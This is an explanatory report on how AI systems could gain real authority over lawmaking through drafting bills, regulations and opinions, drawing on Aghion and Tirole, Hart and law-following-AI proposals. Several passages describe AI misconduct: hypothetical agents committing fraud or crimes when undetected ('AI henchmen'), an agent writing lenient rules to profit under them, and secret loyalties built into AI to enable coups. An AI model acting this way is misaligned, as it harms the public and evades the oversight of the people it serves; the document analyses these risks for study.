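# Channels through which AI systems could lawfully reshape legislatures and courts

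## How law is made and where AI systems enter

Legislatures pass statutes, ministers and agencies write more detailed rules under powers granted by statute, and courts settle what the words mean when people disagree. Legislative staff now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to draft bills, government departments plan to use them to write regulations, and some judges have used them in preparing opinions. Formal authority, the legal right to decide, has stayed with the legislators who vote, the ministers who sign and the judges who rule. It is harder to observe whether they also keep real authority, which is actual control over the outcome.

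Most of these systems rest on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text until it can answer questions, summarise documents and write in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known examples. A base model is a trained model on which many products run. An AI agent takes a goal, plans its own steps and acts on them, for instance by searching a database or sending a message. Two agents with different jobs may share one base model. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Noam Kolt (2026) expects agents that draft legislation and agents that write judicial opinions to share base models, because a handful of leading models perform much better than the rest.

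### From idea to statute

The United Kingdom is a convenient example because its government's guide *Legislative process* (2023) covers lawmaking from start to finish. Other countries arrange the stages differently, but a reader who knows one system can follow most others.

A bill is a proposed law. Any member of Parliament can introduce one, but a government bill starts much earlier, as a department's bid to a Cabinet committee. The committee considers how badly the government needs the bill, how it fits ministers' political priorities, how far the preparatory work has got, and whether ministers could reach a similar result without a bill. Cabinet settles the final list of bills about a month before the parliamentary session opens. Ministers therefore hold the power of agenda-setting, which means deciding which proposals come up for decision.

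An AI system can take part before the bid goes in, while officials are gathering evidence and comparing options. The legal scholar Mauro Zamboni, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026), calls such knowledge work "epistemic" and separates it from legislative judgment, which belongs to democratically authorised bodies. The two are harder to separate in practice, because a minister chooses among the options that a person or an AI system has put in the briefing. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Implementing AI in parliaments* gives a preliminary figure for 2026 of 88% of parliaments using AI in some way, but it doesn't show how closely those uses bear on decisions.

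Once a bill has its slot, the department's policy officials write instructions for its lawyers, who instruct the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, the government's specialist drafters. At least two drafters usually work on a bill. They query the instructions, send drafts back for comment and redraft until the department is satisfied. None of these people has the legal right to make law, though they write most of the statute's words. The Cabinet committee must clear the near-final text before a minister can introduce the bill.

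AI systems can now write the text of laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* that staff in the US Congress use Claude and ChatGPT for bills, and that the lawyers who have to fix these drafts complain that fixing takes longer than drafting. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed an AI-drafted law about water meters, one of several cases that Kolt cites.

Once a bill reaches Parliament, the members decide whether it proceeds and in what form. First reading is a formality at which a clerk reads out the title. At second reading the House debates the bill's principles and votes. A bill that loses goes no further, although government bills rarely lose. A committee then works through the text line by line and decides whether each clause stays. Members can propose amendments in committee and again at the report stage, as long as these stay close to the bill's subject.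 At third reading the House decides on the finished bill, according to UK Parliament's *Bill stages*. The other House repeats the process, and the bill may go back and forth several times before both agree on the wording. An emergency bill can pass in days, while a large one may take a year.

An AI system can draft an amendment or brief a legislator on how to vote, but it cannot vote. Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, took roughly this position in November 2026. She accepted that AI can help draft amendments but insisted that members remain personally responsible for every legislative decision (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*). Her Parliament is preparing new rules on the subject, according to *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026). Canadian legislators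 still disagree about whether lawmakers should use AI at all, as well as how, according to *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (Canadian Press, 2026).

A bill that both Houses have passed becomes an act on Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, and the text is published on a public website. Many provisions take effect only later, commonly after two months or on a date the government picks. Three to five years on, the department should review how the act has worked and report to a Commons committee. That review again consists largely of collecting and comparing evidence, so an AI system could do much of that work.

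### Delegated legislation and the courts

Parliament leaves a great deal of detail to ministers. An act may give a minister the power to make regulations, orders or rules within set limits, and these bind people much as the act does. Lawyers call this delegated or secondary legislation, and officials in the minister's own department draft it, as the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting (ICLR) explains in *How is legislation made?*. It does not go through the readings and committee stage that a bill does, so fewer people review an AI system's draft before it becomes binding. The US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to write regulations with AI, and Kolt also mentions a plan in the United Arab Emirates to draft legislation with AI on a national scale.

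Even carefully drafted statutes contain words that people can read in more than one way. When a dispute over those words reaches a court, the judge has the legal authority to decide what they mean. In common-law countries such as the United Kingdom and the United States, a higher court's ruling also binds lower courts in later cases. Through this system of precedent, a dispute between two parties can settle a statute's meaning for everyone. American courts can also strike down a statute that violates the Constitution or set aside an agency's rule as arbitrary. A legislature that dislikes a court's reading of a statute can usually amend the statute.

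*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely to come before a court. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and usually delegates this power through the Attorney General to lawyers in the Office of Legal Counsel. For the official who has to act on it, the office's opinion may be the final decision on what the law requires.

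Some US federal judges have also used the output of AI systems to research case law and to formulate and draft opinions, though the rulings still take their legal force from the judges. Some judges have done so openly and others, according to Kolt, less openly.

### Three roles for AI agents

So far, AI systems work as people's assistants at all of these stages. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University, is more interested in agents that act with little or no supervision, and sorts them into three roles in relation to law: subjects, consumers, and producers and enforcers.

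Kolt calls an AI agent a "de facto" subject of law when its conduct complies with or breaks a legal rule. The agent is only a "de facto" subject because it has no legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, and so cannot be a defendant. In Kolt's example, a startup founder uses agents instead of hiring staff. One agent scrapes websites for market data and may breach their terms of service. Another prepares glowing forecasts for investors, which might be fraud if a person had written them.

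The same agents become consumers of law when they use legal instruments in their work. They might contract to buy data, negotiate a patent licence, or sue a supplier who fails to deliver. The lawsuits are hypothetical for now, and an agent without legal personhood also lacks standing, the right to bring a particular claim before a court. Several platforms already let AI agents hire humans to act for them, which offers a partial workaround.

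Agents that produce and enforce law would write and interpret legal texts, decide cases, and choose which violations to pursue and against whom. The evidence is better for producing law than for enforcing it, because AI has already helped produce the Brazilian water-meter law and some judicial opinions. Kolt's enforcement examples, such as an agent that spots tax evasion or issues traffic citations from camera footage, are mostly things that agents could do if authorised.

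One agent could hold more than one role, which is the most troubling part of the scheme for lawmaking. An agent that helps write cryptocurrency regulations might make them lenient and then trade under them. Kolt's closest real example comes from a private company. Anthropic has a "constitution" that guides the behaviour of its Claude models, and it credits several Claude models as authors alongside five employees. In many cases the models supplied first-draft text. But the document is not law, and Anthropic invited the contributions. It is evidence that a developer will let a model help write the rules for models, but not that a model has bent those rules in its own favour.

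### Law-following AI

An AI agent that can do a person's office work can also commit crimes on that person's behalf. O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI as a response. Such a system is designed to stay loyal to its principal, the person it works for, but to refuse orders to break the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, specify that the system rejects both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. For example, a system told to raise a company's sales would have to do so without defrauding customers.

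By contrast, what the 2025 article calls an AI henchman treats the law only as a set of risks to its principal. It often obeys the law to avoid attention, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but it commits a crime when doing so would benefit its principal and detection is unlikely. The worry is greatest in government, because a leader who wants to seize power illegally needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. Software that obeys every order and can't be deterred by the threat of prison would remove that obstacle.

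O'Keefe and colleagues would have AI systems give priority to core constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs), though the full list is still open. They do not ask for perfect obedience to every law, and they would allow a system to run some legal risk because it is often unclear what the law requires. In doubtful cases, the system might predict how a court would rule, much as US federal courts do when they apply unsettled state law. In making that prediction, it could not count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence.

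Older proposals of this kind assumed that programmers would have to translate each legal rule into code. A language model can read statutes directly, which makes a much broader range of law usable and lets an agent track changes in it. However, the article acknowledges that no existing training method guarantees that a model will reliably follow the rules it reads.

The law puts duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so strictly speaking there is at present no law for them to follow. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares demanding that they follow the law to telling cows to do so. The paper proposes a new category, the "legal actor", which has duties but need not have any rights. The law already separates the two in the other direction for children, who have rights but owe fewer duties than adults. On this view, an agent qualifies for duties if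 it can reason about a rule and change its conduct to fit. O'Keefe and colleagues think it would be perfectly reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it were able to, and could perceive that somebody was about to commit murder with it.

The proposal does not require the rights that full personhood would add. A court must be able to determine whether the agent broke a duty, and it can do so even if the agent owns nothing and cannot sue. The article does not address whether AI systems should ever have rights.

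*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler option that avoids the new category. Developers could build an agent to follow the rules that would bind a human in its place, whether or not those rules legally apply to the agent. O'Keefe doubts that the comparison with a human will remain useful as agents become less like people. An agent may copy itself, erase its own memory or deal with hundreds of people at once, and a jury would struggle to say what a human who did the same would be guilty of. The comparison also fails for any law written only for AI systems, because no human could break it.

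More than forty scholars attended the workshop in Cambridge in August 2025, and some feared that the legal-actor idea would draw attention away from the companies that develop AI systems. Others found duties without rights unworkable, since a fair finding that an agent broke the law might require a right to counsel or to an appeal. The workshop report accepts this second criticism, which means that a category that began with duties alone now needs at least a few procedural rights. The report adds that agents could still have far fewer rights than most legal persons.

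The main argument for using law as the standard, rather than a developer's own idea of good conduct, is legitimacy. Voters choose the legislators who enact statutes, and courts have settled procedures for resolving disputes about what statutes mean. No company's list of values has comparable backing. But the standard is then only as good as the process that produces it, and the AI system has to keep up with changes in the law. Kolt and colleagues consider it an advantage of a design if developers can quickly add or remove constraints as legislatures enact, amend and repeal laws.

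A law-following AI system obeys the law as it stands. What protects people if the law itself changes?

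## What counts as a lawful transfer of lawmaking power

Law-following AI gives little protection against a change that people make by legal means. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes an AI company that trains a system to carry out any legal instruction, after managers rejected further ethical limits as bad for productivity. The system will then obey unethical but lawful orders, which might include building a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems. Those systems could later help somebody stage a coup.

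A lawful transfer of lawmaking power is a lasting shift of formal or real authority over law from humans to AI systems in which every step was legal at the time. Unlike a coup, it involves no crime. The three conditions are legality, control and duration.

Each step in a transfer of lawmaking power must comply with the law in force when it is taken. If a parliament buys a drafting system, cuts its legal staff and later votes to adopt the system's text without debate, each of these steps is judged separately. A later ban does not make an earlier step unlawful, but a step does not count as lawful if a court later rules that it was unlawful when taken.

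Control means control over the law's content, so a legislature that uses machines to type and print its bills has given up none of it. Duration means that people can no longer reverse the transfer simply by deciding to.

Humans have lawfully transferred lawmaking power to other humans. The UK Parliament lawfully created Canada's Constitution of 1982 by passing an act. Repealing that act now would have no legal effect in Canada, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*.

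### Coups, bribes, influence and delegation

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count an event as a coup attempt only if soldiers or other members of the state apparatus try, illegally and openly, to unseat the sitting chief executive. A lawful transfer of lawmaking power is therefore not a coup, and the chief executive may stay in office throughout. Powell and Thyne rejected 45 alleged coups because they were not illegal. In Syria in 1962, for example, Khaled el-Azm became premier through a vote of confidence, dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree. They judge that these moves increased his power but stayed within the constitution, though he also tried to go beyond it. Large shifts in lawmaking power can apparently happen by legal steps, although in Syria the power went to a person rather than an AI system.

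Bribery can also buy control over a law's content, but it doesn't count as a lawful transfer because paying a legislator for a vote is a crime almost everywhere.

Influence is harder to separate from a transfer, because it is usually legal and can last for decades. A legislator persuaded by an argument still makes the decision, provided that she was able to judge the argument and reject it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. Without them, a legislator's approval may be weak evidence of who chose the policy. This can happen without anyone planning it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that people may come to defer to a system that seems consistently competent, which gives it an informal authority that no one granted. The paper discusses AI systems in general,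 so it gives a reason to look for such deference in legislatures but does not prove that it occurs there.

A minister who lets an AI system draft regulations, and could stop tomorrow, has only lent it power. But the legal right to stop may be worth little if stopping is difficult. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, describe contingent delegation, in which a superior lets a subordinate go ahead and intervenes afterwards only if the subordinate's choice harms her more than intervening would. Their political example is a president whom the legislature can remove, but only by impeachment. The more burdensome intervention is, the larger the losses the superior accepts. A legislature that had dismissed its own drafters might find it so hard to take the work back that it never used its right to do so. Duration is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends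 on how hard the delegation is to reverse as well as on its terms.

### How an adviser can decide without the right to

The economists Aghion and Tirole mainly study companies in which bosses hold the right to decide but subordinates make many of the decisions. In their model, a principal with formal authority and an agent who advises her choose among several projects. The projects look alike to anyone who hasn't investigated them, and at least one would do serious harm.

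The principal investigates the projects and has probability E of learning what each one is worth. Otherwise she learns nothing. The agent does the same with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, she accepts his recommendation, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The agent's choice therefore stands with probability (1 − E)e, and in those cases he has real authority, although she could legally have overruled him.

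Suppose the principal is a legislator, the agent is a drafting system, and each clause of a bill is a separate choice. The legislator independently checks 20% of the clauses, and the system has a usable answer for 95%. The system's choice then stands for (1 − 0.20) × 0.95 = 76% of clauses, although humans still cast every vote. The legislator makes her own informed choice on 20%, and neither has an answer for the remaining 4%. If she checks only 5%, the system's share rises to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

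How much the legislator loses depends on how often she would have made the same choice as the agent. Aghion and Tirole measure this with a congruence parameter, α, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If the principal's favourite project is worth B to her, the agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the probability that both parties prefer the same one. The legislator then gets a clause she would not have chosen in (1 − E)e(1 − α) of cases.

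| Clauses the legislator checks | System's choice stands | She would have chosen differently, α = 0.9 | She would have chosen differently, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 7.6% | 38% |
| 5% | 90% | 9.0% | 45% |

When agreement is close, the drop in checking changes few clauses, but she has lost most of her ability to notice if the agreement breaks down.

A legislator's E can change with the quality of her drafting system, so it isn't a fixed measure of her diligence. Her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E), where the first term is what she gets from her own informed choices, the second is what she gets from the agent's choices, and g(E) is the burden of checking. She gains from checking more until the added burden reaches (1 − αe)B. If α is 0.9, that threshold is 0.55B for a system that has a usable answer half the time and 0.145B, about a quarter as much, for one that has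 an answer 95% of the time. A legislator who checks less as her system improves may therefore be using her time sensibly.

Other pressures have the same effect. A principal with many agents has less attention for each, and one with a short deadline tends to approve proposals after only a quick look. This is likely to happen with emergency bills.

In a company, a subordinate works harder on his proposals when he expects them to stand, so a boss who is too busy to interfere may get better ideas. A legislator who checks a drafting system's work less saves time, but she gets no extra effort from the system, because being overruled does not discourage it.

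The model also gives a reason to be wary of advisers with interests of their own. A second parameter, β, measures how well the agent does when the principal gets her preferred option. The agent gains by helping the principal investigate only if β is greater than e. At e = 0.95, even a fairly well-aligned agent would do better not to help. That result need not apply to a program that has no stake in the outcome, though the company selling it may have one.

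The formula counts every clause equally, but a legislator keeps more power than it implies if the 20% of clauses she checks are the ones that set tax rates and criminal penalties. Aghion and Tirole themselves distinguish a superior who deliberately leaves minor matters alone from one who rubber-stamps out of ignorance. The formula also assumes that checking a clause gives complete knowledge, but a legislator may confirm that a clause works without learning what alternatives the system never offered.

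A bill usually has more than one reader. If five legislators each independently check a random 20% of clauses, the chance that nobody checks a given clause is about 33%, and the system's share drops to 31%. This is a strong argument for having many reviewers, but only if their checks are independent. Aghion and Tirole point out that people who share the benefit of checking are tempted to leave it to each other, and five legislators who rely on the same AI summary may all miss the same thing.

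### Why the law is valid whoever wrote it

A statute is valid law even if nobody checked it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why with the "rule of recognition", the shared test by which officials identify valid law. Hart (1961), in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, illustrates it with a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council. The by-law is valid because the council made it under powers in a minister's order and in the way the order required. The order is valid because a statute let the minister make it. The statute is valid because whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law, which is where the inquiry into validity stops.

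It doesn't matter at any point in this chain who chose the words. If an AI system had written the by-law, the council's power and procedure would have been the same, and so would the result. The quality of the text doesn't matter either. Hart was a legal positivist, meaning he held that law depends on social facts such as enactment and never on merit alone. Legal systems differ in what they count as a source of law, so a country could require human authorship for a law to be valid. Until Brazil does, its water-meter law is as valid as one drafted by a person.

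Hart paired the rule of recognition with a rule of change, which lets a society add, remove and modify its laws (*Legal Positivism*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Most lawful transfers would presumably go through the rule of change. A legislature would pass a statute giving an AI system some power, and officials would recognise the statute in the usual way.

The legality condition works well for ordinary steps but poorly for a change in the standard of legality itself. That standard, the rule of recognition, has no higher law behind it and exists only because officials use it. Hart compares it to the standard metre bar in Paris, which nobody could sensibly measure to see whether it was a metre long. If judges and civil servants gradually began to treat an AI system's output as law in its own right, formal authority would have moved without any statute. A court could call this illegal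 early on, but once every official had accepted the new practice, there would be no agreed test left by which to condemn it.

The public might have little say in such a change. On Hart's account, a legal system needs its officials to accept its rule of recognition, but everyone else only needs to generally obey the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hart saw the danger that law can then become remote from the society living under it.

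### Whether power goes to the system or to people

If real authority leaves the legislator, it may pass to another human. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an AI agent with no ambition of its own is a perfect instrument for whoever sets its goals, permitted actions and the data it relies on. On this view, power passes to the people who design and configure the system.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) gave language models twenty business dilemmas, each with one option that fitted values developers commonly train for, such as safety, and another that served a legitimate commercial aim. He then added pressure, such as telling the models that the company faced bankruptcy. Before the training that instils such values, Meta's Llama model had no overall leaning. When it did start with the value-based option, pressure reversed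 its advice in 67% of cases. After the training, the figure was 9%. Among the other models tested, it was 25% for OpenAI's and 2% for Anthropic's.

The training also changed whose interests Llama ranked first. Shareholders fell from 69% of runs to 28%, and customers rose from 8% to 42%. Park describes the result as stacked delegation, in which an organisation hands judgement to a system whose limits an outside company has already set.

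The models were small and have since been superseded, and the dilemmas concerned companies rather than bills. Some of the rigidity is welcome, because few legislatures would want a system that relaxed its advice on food contamination whenever money was short. The experiment also can't show whether a developer meant to put customers above shareholders, which matters because a developer has real authority over a clause if it can foresee what the system will write and change it. If nobody can, real authority has moved to the system, whether or not the system has goals of its own. Kolt draws a similar line for law enforcement, where companies or governments may direct AI agents for their own ends, but the agents could take the law in unpredictable directions if their controllers lost control.

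Aghion and Tirole's formula also applies to the developer. A company that could retrain its drafting system but never looks at what the system puts into bills is in the same position as a legislator who checks nothing. Aghion and Tirole also suggest finding out who really decides by counting how often the person in charge overrules an adviser (allowing for advisers who hold back proposals they expect to be rejected), by looking at whom the decisions benefit, or by looking at whom outsiders try to win over. If companies started trying to win over the supplier of a parliament's drafting system instead of the legislators, the supplier would probably have real influence over what becomes law.

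A legislator who signs whatever her staff prepare keeps her formal authority but gives her real authority to them, as legislators have often done with staff and lobbyists who write bills. An AI system gains that authority only if the staff also accept whatever it drafts. Even then, she could hire people who read more carefully, so her loss of authority might not last.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal loses control through ignorance and recovers it as soon as she knows enough. A monarch who must by custom assent to every bill lacks control even when fully informed. The monarch might read every clause and object to half of them, but would still have to sign. A bill still needs the monarch's assent to become valid law, but that assent no longer gives any control over what the law contains. Here too the power has gone to humans, the ministers and legislators who settle the text. But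 if a custom grew up that legislators never rejected an AI system's draft, their votes could become the same kind of formality, and better information would not restore their control.

Finally, an AI system that only corrects grammar gains no lawmaking power, and neither does its developer, as long as the corrections leave the legal effect of the text unchanged. This holds even if legislators accept 99% of its changes without looking at them, in which case the formula would attribute nearly every choice to the system. But a grammar correction can change the law, because the position of a comma can determine whether a condition applies to every item in a list or only to the last one.

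## AI systems that draft bills and regulations

A drafter can also decide who wins a case by choosing one ordinary word over another. Suppose a minister wants companies to tell a regulator when thieves steal their customers' data, but wants to spare small companies the paperwork. One drafter might write:

> A company must report any theft of customer data to the regulator within three days. This section does not apply to a company with fewer than 50 employees.

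Another drafter, working from the same instructions, might write:

> A company must report any theft of customer data to the regulator within three days. This section does not apply to a company with fewer than 50 workers.

Suppose also that the country's law counts self-employed people who do the work themselves as "workers" but not as "employees". A delivery company has 12 employees and 300 self-employed couriers, and thieves steal its customers' addresses. The company has three days to report the theft if the law says "workers", but need not tell anyone if it says "employees". Both versions follow the minister's instructions, and a legislator could vote for either without noticing that her vote affected delivery companies.

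A drafter can get similar effects without changing the exception. If the clause treats a report as accepted unless the regulator objects within ten days, an understaffed regulator will accept most reports by default. If the clause takes its definition of "worker" from an employment act, a later amendment to that act will change who has to report data thefts, even if the legislators who vote for it are thinking only about sick pay. Neither version sets a penalty for failing to report. Readers are more likely to miss an omission like this than a badly chosen word.

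TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) quotes Wade Ballou, who headed the drafting office of the US House of Representatives from 2016 to 2024, on the choice between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. Each can carry out an instruction to help people with some expense, but they help different people. A $1,000 deduction saves $200 for somebody taxed at 20%, while a $1,000 credit can save the same person the full $1,000. A grant also reaches people who owe no tax. Ballou expects AI systems to miss these differences. A system that misses them still chooses who gets help, because the bill has to use one of the four.

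Some drafters make such choices deliberately. The political scientist Amy McKay uses the term "microlegislation" for loopholes that a reader may not notice until they take effect. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* argues that AI will let powerful people write their preferences into thousands of special cases and hide some of them. Courts can correct some drafting errors. In 2015, the US Supreme Court excused a typo that had nearly brought down the Affordable Care Act, a major health care reform, but it is harder to see how a court would correct a loophole that works as written.

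A drafter can also gain real authority by writing a longer bill, because legislators can check a smaller share of it. A legislator with time to check 50 clauses can check all of a 50-clause bill but only 5% of a 1,000-clause one.

### From Porto Alegre to Congress

The first enacted law known to have been written by an AI system is a water-meter ordinance that Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed in 2023. According to Schneier on Security, council member Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT for help with both the policy ideas and the wording. The council passed the ordinance unanimously, and Rosário had not told the other members beforehand that an AI system wrote it. They could still read the ordinance and vote against it, so they kept their formal authority and had a fair chance to use it, but they had no reason to read this text differently from any other.

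Several American lawmakers have been more open about using AI. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* recounts that in 2023 Ted Lieu, a congressman from California, introduced a resolution written by ChatGPT that supported Congress's focus on AI. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) lists three more cases. Clyde Vanel, a member of the New York Assembly, used an AI model to research and draft a bill on tenants' access to their rental agreements. Ro Khanna, another California congressman, used ChatGPT for portions of a federal bill, and the Arizona representative Alexander Kolodin used it for part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes. These cases are poor guides to ordinary practice, because politicians who announce that a chatbot wrote their bills invite people to check them.

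Everyday use of AI in drafting is less visible. Stan cites a Politico report in which four aides who help write legislation described AI as an increasingly normal part of work in the House. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Republican aide who writes amendments to spending bills with Microsoft's Copilot, and another aide whose own rule is not to use AI for anything in her boss's name.

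Many AI-generated drafts end up with the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' proposals into statutory text. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* lists wrong terms and incorrect citations among the faults the lawyers have to fix. The claim that fixing an AI draft takes longer than writing a bill from scratch is the informed opinion of one anonymous person who has advised the office on the technology.

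In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, the office prepared 30,494 bills, almost three times as many as members introduced, and 21,484 amendments. Divided among its current staff of 78 attorneys, that would be about 390 bills and 275 amendments each over two years. Gizmodo reported that requests for legislation were 72% higher in 2025 than in 2023. Both years opened a new Congress, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the figure covers requests of every kind and doesn't isolate the effect of AI. One of Politico's anonymous sources blamed much of the increase on people outside Congress who now ask Claude or ChatGPT to write statutory language.

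The complaint is partly reassuring about who decides, because lawyers who spend hours rewriting a draft are not letting it through unread. But correcting citations leaves them less time to ask whether the bill does what its sponsor wants. TaxProf Blog contrasts this with the methods of Ward Hussey, the House's principal tax drafter for much of the postwar period. After members had discussed a bill as a set of ideas, Hussey would question the staff about their policy choices, the consequences and the alternatives. He and his colleague John Buckley wrote the text only after that.

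That order began to reverse long before chatbots. In the mid-1990s the House tax committee started requiring statutory language before its members met to work through a bill. A chatbot takes the change further because it can turn a one-line policy idea into a complete bill. In the data-theft example, the draft would set the threshold at 50, use the word "workers" and omit a penalty before anyone had asked about those points. The sponsor could change any of them, but she would first have to notice that they were choices.

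### Regulations in minutes

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal records and interviews with six employees, that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter had told more than 100 of the department's staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He gave it a topic from the audience, and it produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a planned rule, though one employee recalled that the text of the regulation seemed to be missing.

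Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted staff to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, and thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes of that. According to meeting notes, he told colleagues that they did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one: "We want good enough." This standard matters as much as the speed, because a reviewer who wants a good-enough rule will correct a plain mistake but has little reason to ask whether a different exception or definition would have been better, so Gemini's choice stands even though a person has read it.

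The officials would still decide which rules to write, and they could drop Gemini if they disliked the results. The plan's progress is also unclear. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, but the rule was unpublished at the time. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted that the department was as far ahead as it said, and one of them attributed the claim to marketing.

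Later reports describe a more modest use. Lee (2026) writes in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that by August 2026 the department was using AI agents to sort public comments on proposed rules and detect their sentiment. Sorting comments is a narrower task than drafting, but it may affect which objections the human drafters read. An official who received both the draft and a summary of the objections from AI systems would have little independent information to judge either.

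The Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) requires an additional opportunity for public comment on the department's costliest rules, including those that would cost the economy at least $100 million a year. This gives outsiders another chance to catch a bad clause. But for every significant new regulation, the department must also identify at least ten existing regulatory burdens to revoke. Staff must draft those revocations too, so they will have more text to produce and a stronger reason to produce it quickly.

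Plans to repeal rules with AI have been more ambitious. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk promoted, proposed using AI to rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The expected wave of repeals had not appeared by the time of a later review on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Ohio has used AI to revise its administrative code since 2020, and its former lieutenant governor says that this removed 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation. McQue reports that Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, ordered every state agency to use a system from the company Vulcan Technologies to help cut regulation by a third. Whoever decides that a rule is unnecessary changes the law as much as someone who writes a new one, and a person checking a long list of proposed deletions faces the same shortage of time.

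Faster drafting may save more time for agencies than for legislatures. Schneier on Security points out that drafting rarely delays a law, because most of the time goes on amendments and bargaining. An agency does not have to win a vote among hundreds of members to issue a regulation.

The US Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to give reasoned explanations for their rules. Former federal officials told Bloomberg that courts might overturn actions associated with AI because they lack this reasoning. According to Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, the act also requires agencies to disclose the critical facts behind a proposed rule and explain the assumptions in any computer model they use. These disclosure requirements may not cover every use of AI. They seem to apply more clearly when an agency relies on a model's forecast of crash deaths than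 when it uses a model to edit its prose.

Even an agency that wants to explain its AI system may be unable to. An official can read every word of a draft and still be unable to tell why the system favours one kind of exception over another. Another article in Notice & Comment argues that the standard federal rules for buying commercial products are poorly suited to making suppliers disclose how they trained a model. The Center for Progressive Reform, a policy research organisation, sees the same problem in the use of an AI tool called SweetREX by the federal housing department and the consumer finance regulator.

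### Traces of AI in official texts

Two studies from 2026 try to measure undisclosed AI writing. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) examined written statements to the UK Parliament and motions in the Swedish parliament, the Riksdag. To get human and AI texts on the same subjects, they took 1,400 texts in each language from before ChatGPT's release and had a Gemini model summarise them. They then had Gemini write new Swedish texts from the summaries, and both Gemini and a GPT model write new English ones.

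They trained a simple program to tell AI texts from human ones. Every word, and every pair of neighbouring words, gets a weight that starts at (c₁ − c₀)/(c₁ + c₀), where c₁ is how often it occurs in the AI texts and c₀ is how often it occurs in the human ones. A phrase that appears 30 times in AI texts and 10 times in human texts starts at 0.5. Training adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. To classify a new text, the program adds up the text's weights and a constant, and labels the text AI-written if the total is zero or more. On paragraphs not used in training, it was right 95% of the time in English and 97% in Swedish.

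The researchers ran the AI-text detection program on 4,209 UK statements and 13,565 Swedish motions from 2021 to April 2026. They judged each text as a whole and separately counted the texts in which the program confidently labelled at least one paragraph as AI-written. The earliest texts predate ChatGPT's public release, so the program's detections in them are almost certainly false positives.

| Texts | What the program labelled as AI-written | Earliest period (false positives) | Latest period |
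|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish motions | Whole text | 0.03% | 6.47% |
| Swedish motions | At least one paragraph | 0.99% | 9.43% |
| UK written statements | Whole text | 0.13% | 2.12% |
| UK written statements | At least one paragraph | 2.35% | 15.45% |

The paragraph method makes more errors because the program classifies each paragraph separately and can be wrong about any of them. If its error rate had stayed the same, about 13% of recent UK statements and 8% of recent Swedish motions would contain AI-written paragraphs. But the UK rate had already reached 3.5% in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only about the last month of the year, so the error rate can evidently change over time.

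The Swedish results for whole texts are the most reliable. The rate rose in every session, and the program made only one error in the earliest. The UK rate stayed below 0.3% until 2025 and then jumped to 2.12% in 2026, but the 2026 data cover less than four months. If statements appeared at a steady pace, that rate would represent only about half a dozen of them. A search for the names of popular models and related terms, with every match checked by hand, found no disclosure of AI use in the Swedish or UK texts.

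A Swedish motion is a member's proposal to the parliament, and a UK written statement gives Parliament information, so neither is enacted law. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) therefore has a misleading headline, since the study covered no laws and deliberately left out transcribed speeches. The study does show that unlabelled AI text reaches official parliamentary documents, which makes it plausible that some reaches bills unlabelled too.

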